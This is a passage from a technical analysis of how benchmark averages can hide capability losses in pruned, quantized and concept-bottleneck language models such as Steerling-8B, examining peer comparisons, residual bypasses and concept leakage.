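All eight benchmarks in the OLMoE table supply the possible answers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a pruned model with and without such options. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, using WANDA, which deletes weights with small values and weak inputs. They then asked the model 200 questions in each of nine languages, always with a passage that contained the answer. In one format, the model had to write the answer. In another, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to four possible answers and counted the highest as its choice.

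The researchers used several languages because one round of pruning lowered accuracy much more in some than in others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili, which gave them many errors to study.

The central comparison uses only questions that the original model got right in both multiple-choice and written formats. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Guessing can't explain this, because a model that had lost an answer would choose correctly only a quarter of the time and otherwise fail in both formats, and the pruned model failed few questions in both.

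Wen and colleagues also divided each drop by the accuracy the model had available to lose, to correct for the different starting points. The model lost 21% of that accuracy when it had to write the answer, 10% when it saw the options but still had to write the answer, and 5% on multiple choice. A developer who ran only the multiple-choice test would have reported about a quarter of the loss found when the model wrote answers without seeing the options.

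Most of the missing answers were still recoverable. When the pruned model could choose the correct answer but not write it, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among its predictions, and ordinary decoding takes only the first. With ten random attempts per question, the original model answered 57.0% of questions correctly at least once and the pruned model 56.3%, though their single-attempt scores were 46.9% and 37.8%. One worked example in the prompt narrowed the gap in Arabic from 12.5 points to 1.0.

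This still counts as a capability loss, because ten attempts take ten times as much compute and somebody has to recognize the correct one. But the worked example may have helped partly by showing the expected answer format, in which case some of the original loss came from formatting.

Written accuracy also fell faster than multiple-choice accuracy in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, and on a second set of questions. But Qwen models below 8 billion parameters lost multiple-choice accuracy at least as fast as written accuracy, so a multiple-choice test would have revealed the loss in those models. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that pruned models often do well at retrieval and multiple choice but fail when they have to generate text.

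Hooker and colleagues, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), found that compressed image classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while behaving differently on a narrow subset of images. For language models, Wen and colleagues cite LLM-KICK, a 2024 benchmark which showed that a compressed model can still predict text about as well as before while doing worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that shrinking a model by more than 30% clearly damaged its recall of facts from training, but that models 60% to 70% smaller could still use information supplied in the prompt. The small loss in English in *The Benchmark Illusion*, where the passage supplied the answer, fits that result, but the large loss in Swahili suggests that the ability to use supplied information does not hold up equally well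 in every language.

### Which part of an action fails first

Unlike a written answer, a command to a machine usually can't be partly right. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a request such as "dim the bedroom light to 50" into a command. They split each command into four parts: the operation (set), the device (the bedroom light), the argument (brightness) and the value (50). They pruned four Qwen models in several ways, gave all of them the same further training on smart-home data, and tested them on more than 19,500 requests.

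The device and the value, which depend on the particular home, failed sooner than the operation and the argument. In the three models without experts, pruning by 50% reduced accuracy by 24.2 points on the device, 21.1 on the operation, 20.7 on the value and 14.5 on the argument. Zhang and colleagues think this is because operations and arguments come from a short list that repeats constantly in training, while the model has to look up the device and the value in the request and the description of the home. The gap between device and operation is only three points, so the order of failure is just a tendency.

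The change in refusals was much larger. Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the requests it could have carried out. After one method pruned it by half, it refused 80.8% of them. The same pruned model correctly did nothing on 99.9% of impossible requests, such as changing a device that the home doesn't have. A developer who measured only impossible requests would conclude that the model was almost perfect.

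An overall score can also hide failure on whole categories of requests. In HomeBench, the largest public dataset in the study, 6,862 of the 17,366 test requests are impossible, so a model that refused everything would score about 40%. Only 245 requests either involve several actions that are all possible or need clarification, so a model that failed all of them would lose at most 1.4 points.

### When little is lost, or better methods restore it

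In many of these experiments, the average hid nothing important because the losses were small. Quantized models in the survey by Ning and colleagues often matched their originals. Qwen2.5-32B had the same whole-prompt score on IFEval after one form of 4-bit quantization and a slightly higher score after another. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score fell from 43% to 35%, so the result depends on the model.

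When Zhang and colleagues pruned 10% from each model without experts, seven of eight combinations of model and method lost less than 0.6% accuracy. Removing 70% of the experts from the fourth model, a 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, changed its accuracy by −0.37%, too little to distinguish from noise. Accuracy by type of request also stayed fairly stable, so in this case the average does not hide a collapse in one skill.

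Results on individual requests were less stable. Across ten versions of that model, with 0% to 90% of the experts removed, 14.1% of HomeBench requests changed between right and wrong at least once. This rose to 24.9% for requests that involve several actions, all of them possible, or that need clarification. When the researchers ran the unpruned model three times with random sampling, 24.1% of the same type of request changed between runs. The two tests used different settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of these requests were borderline before pruning and that the changes may not be hidden damage.

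A loss can also come from a poor pruning procedure. In 2023 a benchmark of harder tasks called "Sparsity May Cry" reported that every leading pruning method failed on them, sometimes with only 5% of the weights removed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, models did no better than guessing at 10% to 20% sparsity. Kurtic, Hoefler and Alistarh (2023), in *How to Prune Your Language Model*, repeated the experiment on the same model, RoBERTa-large, and attributed the failures mostly to the procedure. The benchmark had pruned the embeddings, which turn words and their positions into numbers, and the small final layer that picks the answer. It had also given every model the same three passes through the training data to recover, regardless of how much it had lost.

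Kurtic and colleagues left those components unpruned, trained for longer and had the pruned model imitate the original's predictions. They could then remove 80% to 90% of the weights and recover most of the accuracy. The comparison favours them somewhat, since the embeddings they left unpruned hold 14.5% of the model's parameters. In another experiment, they pruned every component, as in the benchmark, but used a better criterion for choosing which weights to remove. Even without retraining, the model didn't collapse until about 80% sparsity.

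The result matters for interpretability constraints because methods for imposing them are new, so a large loss on one skill may reflect an early method that someone will soon improve. But better methods don't always even out the loss. When Wen and colleagues selected which weights to remove using text in all the tested languages instead of English alone, accuracy rose in both formats, but the gap between choosing an answer and writing one stayed at about 44 points.

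### Do correlations between benchmarks justify the average?

The main argument for averaging benchmark scores is that they tend to rise and fall together. If one underlying ability drives most of them, the mean is a good measure of that ability, and a single low score is more likely to be noise than a lost skill.

The evidence for such a factor is substantial. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the main factor accounted for almost 70% in another dataset, with up to two smaller factors. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks and cites an earlier study of 591 models that found 66%. Scores on different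 tests were less closely related in an early analysis of 29 models described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), where the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56.

Even if the common factor explains 75% of the variance in a test's scores, the unexplained part has a standard deviation half as large as that of the scores themselves. On a test where models typically differ by 15 points, an ordinary model will often score seven or eight points away from what its general ability predicts, which is about the size of many losses reported for constrained models.

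The larger difficulty is that these studies compare ordinary models with one another. A simple version of the factor model writes the score of model $m$ on test $i$ as

$$s_{im}=\mu_i+\lambda_i g_m+u_{im},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score on the test, $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and $u_{im}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. A constraint then changes the score by $\lambda_i\,\Delta g+\Delta u_i$. Ordinary models differ greatly in size, training data and age, so differences in $g$ dominate and the tests correlate. Krakauer notes that comparing early models, which are bad at everything, with late ones, which are good at everything, inflates the correlations. None of this tells us how large $\Delta u_i$ is when someone restricts one particular network. People with a strong right arm usually have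 a strong left one, but breaking the right arm doesn't weaken the left.

Psychologists call this the problem of measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people of equal ability get the same results whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, a score means different things for different groups. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), factor analysis assumes that the loadings are the same for everyone tested, and research on language models has largely not examined that assumption. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that this assumption can't be taken for granted even between ordinary models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

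Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared thousands of models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, to find questions on which some families did better than their overall ability predicted. They then kept only the half of each benchmark where this happened least. Overall rankings changed little, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Keeping a random half of the questions reversed 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, their selection made no more difference than a random one.

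This supports relying on averages when the differences between ordinary models are large, but undermines relying on them when the differences are small. A constrained model probably differs from its baseline in more unusual ways than Llama differs from Qwen, although the study included no constrained models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, makes the similar practical point that whether two questions are redundant depends on which models are being tested.

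If pruning or quantizing a model simply made it less able in general, its skills should decline in roughly fixed proportions. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed twelve public models and measured how much worse each became at predicting correct answers in mathematics, programming and question answering. The skill that suffered most varied from one series of models to another. In more controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of small research models, losses in mathematics and programming followed a common curve as pruning increased. Question answering did not follow that curve, and it improved at some levels of pruning. The study used only 64 examples per skill, so the finer differences may be noise, but some pairs of skills seem to stay correlated under compression while others do not.

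In Krakauer's analysis, MMLU and HumanEval have the two highest loadings on the general factor, so an ordinary model's score on one is a good guide to its score on the other. This relationship failed completely in the pruned Qwen3-Coder-Next. Pruning with general text lowered its HumanEval score by 68 points, while its MMLU score fell only from 76.7% to 71.2%. Anyone relying on the correlation to infer programming ability from MMLU would have expected a modest decline.

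The correlation may also be weakening among ordinary models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialize models in extended reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so the evidence is weak.

The defence works best for a constraint that affects a model in the same way as making it smaller, because the correlations describe ordinary models of different sizes. The developer has to show that the constraint has this effect, which requires the separate scores that the average replaced.

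## Concept bottlenecks and the claim of 90% of baseline

The claim that Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of comparable models is based on a mean over seven benchmarks, so it could hide a concentrated loss, as the means for pruned models did. It is also harder to interpret than a pruning result because Steerling-8B has no unconstrained original to test. The developers instead compared it with models that other organizations had built from different data and with more compute. Information can also reach the output without passing through any concept, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model used the concepts to get its answers.

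### How a concept bottleneck works

The original concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues is a classifier that works in two steps:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\; y.$$

Here $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and $\psi$ computes the answer $y$ from those scores. Suppose the task is to identify birds in photographs. The first step estimates whether the bird has a hooked beak or a red breast, and the second names the species from these estimates alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalizes errors in each. A person who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see whether the answer changes.

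This strict form can reduce capability because the second step can use only the listed concepts. If two species differ only in leg length, and that isn't on the list, the second step can't tell them apart. Ten yes-or-no concepts can separate at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of input. Language is a hard case because the next token can depend on almost anything, including how many brackets are still open or which digit to carry in a sum, and nobody has a complete list.

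### How Steerling-8B adapts the design

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state $h$, for each position in the text. An output layer then turns $h$ into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between these two layers. One part of the module estimates the activity of 33,732 known concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Madsen and colleagues built an automatic annotator to label about 11 billion chunks of training text with these concepts. Another part estimates the activity of 101,196 unknown concepts, which are unlabeled and which the model learns on its own during training.

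Each concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The module multiplies each direction by the concept's activity and adds up the results, which gives a total $\hat{k}$ for the known concepts and a total $\hat{u}$ for the unknown ones. Whatever these two totals fail to reproduce goes into a residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The output layer receives the sum

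$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Because the output layer is linear, the logit for a token $y$ splits into the same three parts:

$$\ell_y = W_y\cdot\hat{k} \;+\; W_y\cdot\hat{u} \;+\; W_y\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for that token. A user can therefore read off exactly how much the concept of Mediterranean cuisine added to the score for "olive". After a later stage of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

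Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives $\bar{h} = h$. The output layer receives the same input as it would without the module, so the finished model's concepts describe the hidden state without restricting what reaches the output layer. In the bird example, this would be like giving the second step the concept scores along with everything in the photograph that the scores left out.

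Any loss of capability must therefore arise in training. The extra objectives push the transformer towards hidden states that concepts can describe, and the module uses parameters and compute. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, Madsen and colleagues also randomly removed part of it during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later.

Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in being a diffusion model. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens whose blanks it can fill in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this method partly for interpretability. A model that has seen many blanks in training has learned to represent missing information, so researchers can measure a word's influence by replacing it with a blank.

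### How the claim developed

The developers first described the cost without giving a percentage. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) wrote that they had scaled the design up "without sacrificing performance" and called interpretability a "fixed tax". Their company, Guide Labs, released the model's weights in February 2026 and, in the announcement *Steerling-8B*, described the model's performance as "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

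The 10% figure appeared in June 2026, when Madsen and colleagues announced their technical report. They compared Steerling-8B with six open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute, and found that it came within about 10% of them on average. Calling this "90% of baseline" changes its meaning slightly, because none of the six is a version of Steerling-8B without the concept module.

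The 90% figure is easy to reconstruct from the published scores. The six models (LLaMA 2 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 1 7B, LLaDA 8B, LLaMA 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) average 57.8% over the seven benchmarks. Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, which is 89% of their average.

| Benchmark | Chance | Steerling-8B | Mean of six peers | Plain ratio | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 70.3% | 77.7% | 91% | 86% |
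| WinoGrande | 50% | 64.2% | 74.1% | 87% | 59% |
| PIQA | 50% | 75.9% | 79.0% | 96% | 89% |
| MMLU | 25% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 79% | 63% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 52.3% | 54.4% | 96% | 93% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 101% | 101% |
| MATH | 0% | 8.0% | 16.9% | 47% | 47% |
| Mean | 25% | 51.6% | 57.8% | 89% | 81% |

Guessing would earn an average of 25% on these tests. If we subtract that from both scores, Steerling-8B reaches 81% of its peers' mean, so the shortfall is 19% instead of 11%. The largest shortfalls are on MATH (competition problems), WinoGrande and MMLU.

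The weak MATH result barely affects the mean because the peers also did badly on that test. Steerling-8B scored less than half what they did, but this lowers its seven-test mean by only 1.3 points. If it had failed every MATH problem, it would still have reached 87% of the peer mean. A test that is difficult for every model has little influence on the average, even if it measures the skill a reader cares about most.

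The parity on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, also depends on which peers are included. The six peers' scores range from 13.1% to 70.3%. Steerling-8B scored far above LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek but below the other four, which average 58.2%. Its score is 76% of that average.

The choice of peers affects the overall figure just as much. Steerling-8B's mean is 107% of LLaMA 2's but 77% of OLMo 2's. The comparison with OLMo 2 is probably too harsh, because Madsen and colleagues took most of the peers' scores from the developers' own reports, and those developers may have run the tests differently. OLMo 2's reported score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, is 79.8%, while no other peer scored above 53.2%. The gap looks more like a difference in test format than in ability. If OLMo 2 had scored 53% on ARC-Challenge, Steerling-8B's mean would have been 81% of OLMo 2's.

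LLaDA may be the most informative comparison, since it is also a diffusion model of about the same size, though it used about twice the compute. Steerling-8B beat it on ARC-Challenge and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and nearly matched it on HellaSwag. But LLaDA scored 65.9% on MMLU to Steerling-8B's 46.4%, and 70.3% on GSM8K to Steerling-8B's 44.4%. Steerling-8B's overall mean is 84% of LLaDA's. The June announcement describes Steerling-8B as ahead of models trained with comparable budgets. It lists LLaMA 2, DeepSeek and LLaDA at about twice Steerling-8B's compute, but Steerling-8B is ahead of only the first two.

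None of the seven benchmarks in the comparison with peers tests programming, so the 10% figure doesn't measure programming ability. Madsen and colleagues did run two programming tests when they compared Steerling-8B before and after its later training. The finished base model scored 8.5% on HumanEval and 11.0% on MBPP.

### When the model has to write its answers

Madsen and colleagues also trained a version of Steerling-8B to follow instructions and compared it with the instruction-following versions of five of the peers, leaving out Gemma. They scored this version only on text it generated. Its mean score on six benchmarks was 33.6%, which is 74% of the peers' mean of 45.4%.

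The two comparisons use different tests, but four appear in both: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and MATH. On those four, with the same five peers, Steerling-8B's base version reached 88% of the peer mean and its instruction-following version 72%. Steerling-8B's mean rose only from 37.8% to 38.7%, while the peers' mean rose from 42.8% to 53.5%.

Pruned models often lost more when they had to write an answer than when they could choose one, and Steerling-8B might have a similar weakness. But the change of format also affected the peers' scores, very unevenly. LLaDA went from 45.9% to 88.5% on ARC-Challenge, which is hard to explain as new knowledge of science. The quality of the instruction training also matters. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, the peers' mean still rose by 21 points, against about five for Steerling-8B. Better instruction data for the other models could account for much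 of that difference, and the comparison provides no way to separate this from an effect of the concept module.

### What else could explain the shortfall

All six peers used more training compute than Steerling-8B, which is the strongest point in its favour. An ordinary model trained with Steerling-8B's compute budget would probably also have scored below the peers' mean, perhaps by as much as Steerling-8B did.

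Madsen and colleagues also traced several weak results to mistakes unrelated to concepts. Their main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens, of which slightly more than 100 billion were mathematics and code. After this run, the model scored 14.0% on GSM8K. Training on a further 10 billion tokens from a mixture rich in mathematics raised the score to 44.1% with the concept module still in place, so the shortage of mathematics in the main run had clearly lowered the earlier score.

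The researchers blame the MMLU result on the masking schedule. The share of hidden tokens rose from about 20% at the start of the main run to about 80% at the end. MMLU accuracy peaked around the midpoint, then fell by roughly a quarter. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the same checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens with two different schedules. The model scored 28.0% on MMLU with heavy masking and 41.6% with a uniform mix of light and heavy masking. That 13.6-point difference is larger than Steerling-8B's final 12.5-point shortfall against its peers on MMLU.

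These experiments show that data and masking can change scores by as much as the entire gap under discussion, but they don't show that the constraint has no effect on scores. The final stage of training used better data and gentler masking, and the shortfall on MMLU and MATH remained. That stage may have only partly repaired the damage from the earlier schedule, or the concept module may be responsible for some of the remaining shortfall.

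Steerling-8B also had advantages over some of its peers, which would make the constraint's effect on performance look smaller than it is. Madsen and colleagues chose a filtered web dataset because it gave the best downstream results of any large public dataset, and they took their later data mixture from OLMo 2's developers. LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, before either was available. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 with half the compute could come from more than two years of progress in preparing data. The comparison can't isolate the constraint's effect, which could be larger or smaller than it appears.

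Training an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data, masking schedule and training stages as Steerling-8B, but no concept module, would largely settle how much the module reduces capability. Steerling-8B's main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 320 GPUs, and the control would need about the same.

### The controlled comparison

Madsen and colleagues did run controlled experiments with smaller models. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, using the same data, optimizer and learning rate. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss possible at that budget. They counted the concept module's operations as part of the budget, so a constrained model had to be smaller or train on less text.

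The researchers say the constraint raises loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. If that holds for large models, it is an important result, because a penalty that grew with scale would make the design useless for the most capable systems.

They don't give the size of the offset in nats, however, and a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. For the ordinary next-token models, the fitted loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060. If a constrained model's loss were 2% higher than that of an ordinary model with the same compute, its compute-equivalent would be

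$$1.02^{-1/0.060} \approx 0.72,$$

or 72%. If its loss were 5% higher, the compute-equivalent would be 44%.

The evidence for a fixed offset is also weaker than the June announcement suggests. In the announcement, Madsen and colleagues say that models with and without concepts improve with "the same slope". But in the technical report, the fitted exponents are −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them for next-token models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for diffusion models. The 90% confidence intervals don't overlap in either pair. Taken literally, these fits mean that the constrained models improve faster with compute and would eventually overtake the others.

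Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. They gave every model the same library of concepts, and the concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% at 8 billion parameters. This handicaps the small constrained models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The gap probably does shrink over the tested range for this reason, but that gives little information about whether it levels off, disappears or grows at larger sizes.

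The fitted limits, meaning the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, are even less certain. For next-token models, the estimate is 1.86 nats without concepts and 1.19 with them. For diffusion models, it is 2.66 without and 1.94 with. An advantage of 0.7 nats for the constrained models would be extraordinary, and nothing in the design would produce it. The intervals are wide enough that the advantage need not be real. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval is about 0.14 to 2.47 nats.

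The compute budgets in the sweep span a factor of about 50, although the researchers describe their tests as covering three orders of magnitude. The range shared by models with and without concepts spans a factor of about ten. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest budget for constrained models and 760 times as much as the largest for unconstrained ones.

The researchers did check one long extrapolation. From the small diffusion models with concepts, they predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61 nats, and it reached 2.72. This is useful to anyone planning to train such a model, because it suggests that performance won't collapse unexpectedly at larger sizes. But it compares constrained models only with other constrained models. The prediction would have been just as accurate whether an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reached 2.7 nats or 2.5.

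The controlled test also holds the type of model fixed, so it can't measure any capability lost by choosing diffusion, which Madsen and colleagues did partly because it made the model easier to interpret. If diffusion models learn less from the same compute than next-token models, that difference should count against the design as a whole. Their losses can't settle the question, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimated upper bound, and different ways of calculating it changed the fitted limit from 1.9 to 3.4 nats for the same models. LLaDA's strong scores suggest that diffusion need not be a serious handicap.

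### Benchmarks in matched experiments

The scaling experiments compare capability by loss alone. Ismail and colleagues had earlier reported benchmark scores for smaller models with and without the concept module. They trained next-token and diffusion models at three sizes and tracked average accuracy on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande. The accuracy curves with and without the module nearly overlapped, especially for the larger models.

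This is evidence that the module doesn't badly damage the general ability these tests measure, but it is limited evidence about anything else. None of the tests involves programming or a multi-step calculation. All five are multiple choice, and guessing would average 35%. Small models often score only modestly above that, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The experiment also used the same transformer in both versions and added the concept module to the constrained models, so they had more parameters.

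A narrower experiment in the technical report changes just one part of the design. Madsen and colleagues wanted users to be able to steer the model by strengthening a concept, and they added short phases of training to teach it to respond. They ran the same 10 billion tokens of further training with and without these phases:

| Benchmark | Without steering phases | With steering phases |
|---|---|---|
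| MMLU | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| GSM8K | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| HellaSwag | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| WinoGrande | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The mean changed by less than a tenth of a point. The largest drop, 1.6 points on GSM8K, is about what chance would produce on a test of 1,319 questions. For this one component of the constraint, the separate scores support the claim that the loss in performance is small.

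No experiment measures whether the concept module as a whole makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. The comparison with peers includes mathematics and broad knowledge but doesn't isolate the module's effect. The controlled experiments isolate it reasonably well but measure only loss, or average accuracy on easy multiple-choice tests. Neither tests long tasks or unfamiliar kinds of input.

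### How the residual can absorb the cost

The discussion so far has been about how capable the model is with its residual in place. The residual is a bypass channel, which carries information to the output without passing it through an interpretable part. If the concepts can't represent something the task requires, the residual can carry it and the model can keep its score. The explanation is then less complete, which no capability benchmark will detect.

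Madsen and colleagues measure how much goes through the concepts. If the known concepts add $a$ to a token's logit, the unknown concepts add $b$ and the residual adds $r$, their measure, called concept contribution, is

$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}.$$

It averaged 0.876 for the finished base model. The numerator includes the unknown concepts, whose meanings nobody fixed in advance, so 0.876 is not the share of each prediction explained by the 33,732 named concepts. That share can't be calculated from the average.

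The absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts subtract 9, and the residual adds 2. The logit is 3, and the residual supplies two thirds of it, but the concept contribution is still 19/21, or about 90%.

A small residual can also decide which token the model chooses. If the concepts give "Paris" a score of 10.0 and "London" 10.2, and the residual adds 1 to "Paris" and nothing to "London", the model chooses "Paris" because of the residual, even though the concepts contribute 91% of that token's score. This matters most when the scores are close, and getting a fact or a step of arithmetic right may well depend on such a close decision.

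The most direct way to measure how much a strict bottleneck reduces performance is to remove the residual. Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one with a residual and one without. The version without it had a higher loss from the start and never caught up. Its HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other version. That is 86% of the other version's score, but guessing scores 25%, so the strict version kept only 6 of the 11 points above chance, or 55%. The researchers called the penalty large and persistent and kept the residual.

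February's announcement appears to report the opposite result. Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished Steerling-8B and found "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. Both findings can be true if the residual matters more during training than afterwards. Steerling-8B had been trained with parts of its residual missing, so it may have learned to encode most of the information useful for these benchmarks in the concepts.

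The strict version may have done so badly because of how it was trained. A network learns by passing its prediction errors backwards through the layers that produced them. In Steerling-8B's design, errors can't pass back to the transformer through the unknown concepts' estimates, but the residual gives them another route. Without it, the transformer may have received a poorer training signal, in which case a better training method could make a strict bottleneck reduce performance much less. This is a guess, and one small experiment can't confirm it.

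If removing the residual from the finished model does little harm, the developers could make a stronger claim than they did, because the concepts fully account for the predictions of the model without its residual. That model's scores on mathematics, programming and long written answers would show what the interpretable part can do by itself. A small effect on several benchmarks is encouraging, but those benchmarks could again be the ones least sensitive to what was removed.

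In another experiment at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, the researchers compressed the table of directions for the unknown concepts, which would be about 15 times larger in Steerling-8B without compression. Loss, HellaSwag and the MMLU measure stayed the same, but concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the residual's share of each prediction roughly doubled. Anyone tracking only capability would have concluded that the compression had no downside.

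### Leakage through the named concepts

The score for a named concept can also carry information other than the concept itself, which researchers call concept leakage. In the bird classifier, the score for "red breast" might be 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another that looks equally red. If the second step learns to use this difference to tell the species apart, the classifier becomes more accurate, but a person who reads 0.91 as "probably has a red breast" doesn't see that the score also indicates the species.

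Leakage therefore makes the accuracy lost to a bottleneck look smaller than it is. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of input, but ten scores with several decimal places can distinguish far more. The accuracy of a leaky bottleneck doesn't measure how well the named concepts suffice for the task.

One remedy, which Koh and colleagues used, is to train the second step on the true concept labels. It is then never trained on the predicted scores, so it can't learn to exploit their small variations. But the true labels aren't available when someone uses the model. Madsen and colleagues compromised by replacing the model's estimates of the known concepts with the true labels some of the time. They began by using only the labels, then reduced this to half the time during the main training run.

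They also tested reducing this share to zero early in training. Loss, HellaSwag and the MMLU measure were unaffected, but the concepts fit their labels less well. The researchers had a language model look at the tokens each concept promotes and rate from 1 to 5 how well they fit its label. A 3 means that the tokens partially represent the concept, with significant unrelated material. The average rating was about 3.7 when half the labels remained and 2.6 when none did.

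This is the clearest case in the Steerling work of an interpretability loss that doesn't show up in benchmarks. Two models performed equally well, but the labels in one were a much poorer guide to what its concepts did. A developer comparing only their capabilities would have had no reason to prefer the more understandable model.

The finished Steerling-8B scored 3.77 for its base version and 3.81 after instruction training. But the penalty Madsen and colleagues use to measure overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. If the unknown concepts carry some of the same information as the named ones, a user who suppresses a named concept may leave some of that information in place.

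Leakage could also come from poor labels in the original data, but the available evidence suggests the labels are sensible. Human raters saw words typical of a concept and rated several possible labels for it without knowing who had written them. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. The harder problem is getting a model to keep using the concepts as their labels suggest.

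### A stricter definition of interpretability

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition that leaves less room for a bypass. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. Once the concepts are fixed, nothing else should be able to change the prediction. The model should also combine concepts only in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

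Steerling-8B fails the second requirement whenever its residual changes a prediction. Leakage violates the first, because a concept in the model then no longer matches what the user means by it. Whether a sum over as many as 160 concepts meets the third depends on the user. Madsen and colleagues' definition of interpretability covers specific questions about an output and allows for an unexplained part, provided that the developer reports its size. They don't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

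Barbiero and colleagues call the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They argue that a model can be fully expressive and still satisfy their requirements. They report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. They handle the residual by shielding the interpretable part from it and preserving the interpretable properties in the part that includes it.

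How much such a match proves depends on whether the two models have the same transformer or the same total number of parameters. The choice matters most for small models. In the Steerling experiments, adding the concept module takes one transformer from 9 million parameters to 83 million, but takes a larger one only from 3.2 billion to 3.5 billion. The smaller interpretable model therefore has nine times as many parameters as a baseline with the same transformer, and if the totals are held equal, its transformer has to be far smaller than the baseline's. The same constraint could then appear to have no effect on capability in the first comparison and a large effect in the second.

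## What is held equal when sparse and modular models are compared

Researchers comparing a constrained model with its baseline choose a quantity to hold equal, such as loss, number of weights, training data or compute. The constrained model can't match the baseline on everything at once, so it does worse on something they let vary. At equal loss, for example, it may show no drop in capability but need twice as many weights, and a reader who saw only the capability scores would think the constraint had no drawback.

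Whether a sparse model scores above or below a dense one can depend on which parameter count is held equal. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, but a mixture of experts uses only some of them, so its active parameters are fewer than its total. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores on eight benchmarks for several models trained on 100 billion tokens. OLMoE, the small mixture of experts from the pruning experiments, has 6.9 billion parameters, about 1.3 billion of them active, and averaged 50.2%. A dense model with 3.8 billion parameters averaged 52.0%, and one with 1.3 billion averaged 48.4%. OLMoE scores 1.8 points below a dense model with little more than half its total parameters, and 1.8 points above one with the same number of active parameters. Different developers trained these models, so neither gap isolates the effect of the design.

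### How weight-sparse models are trained

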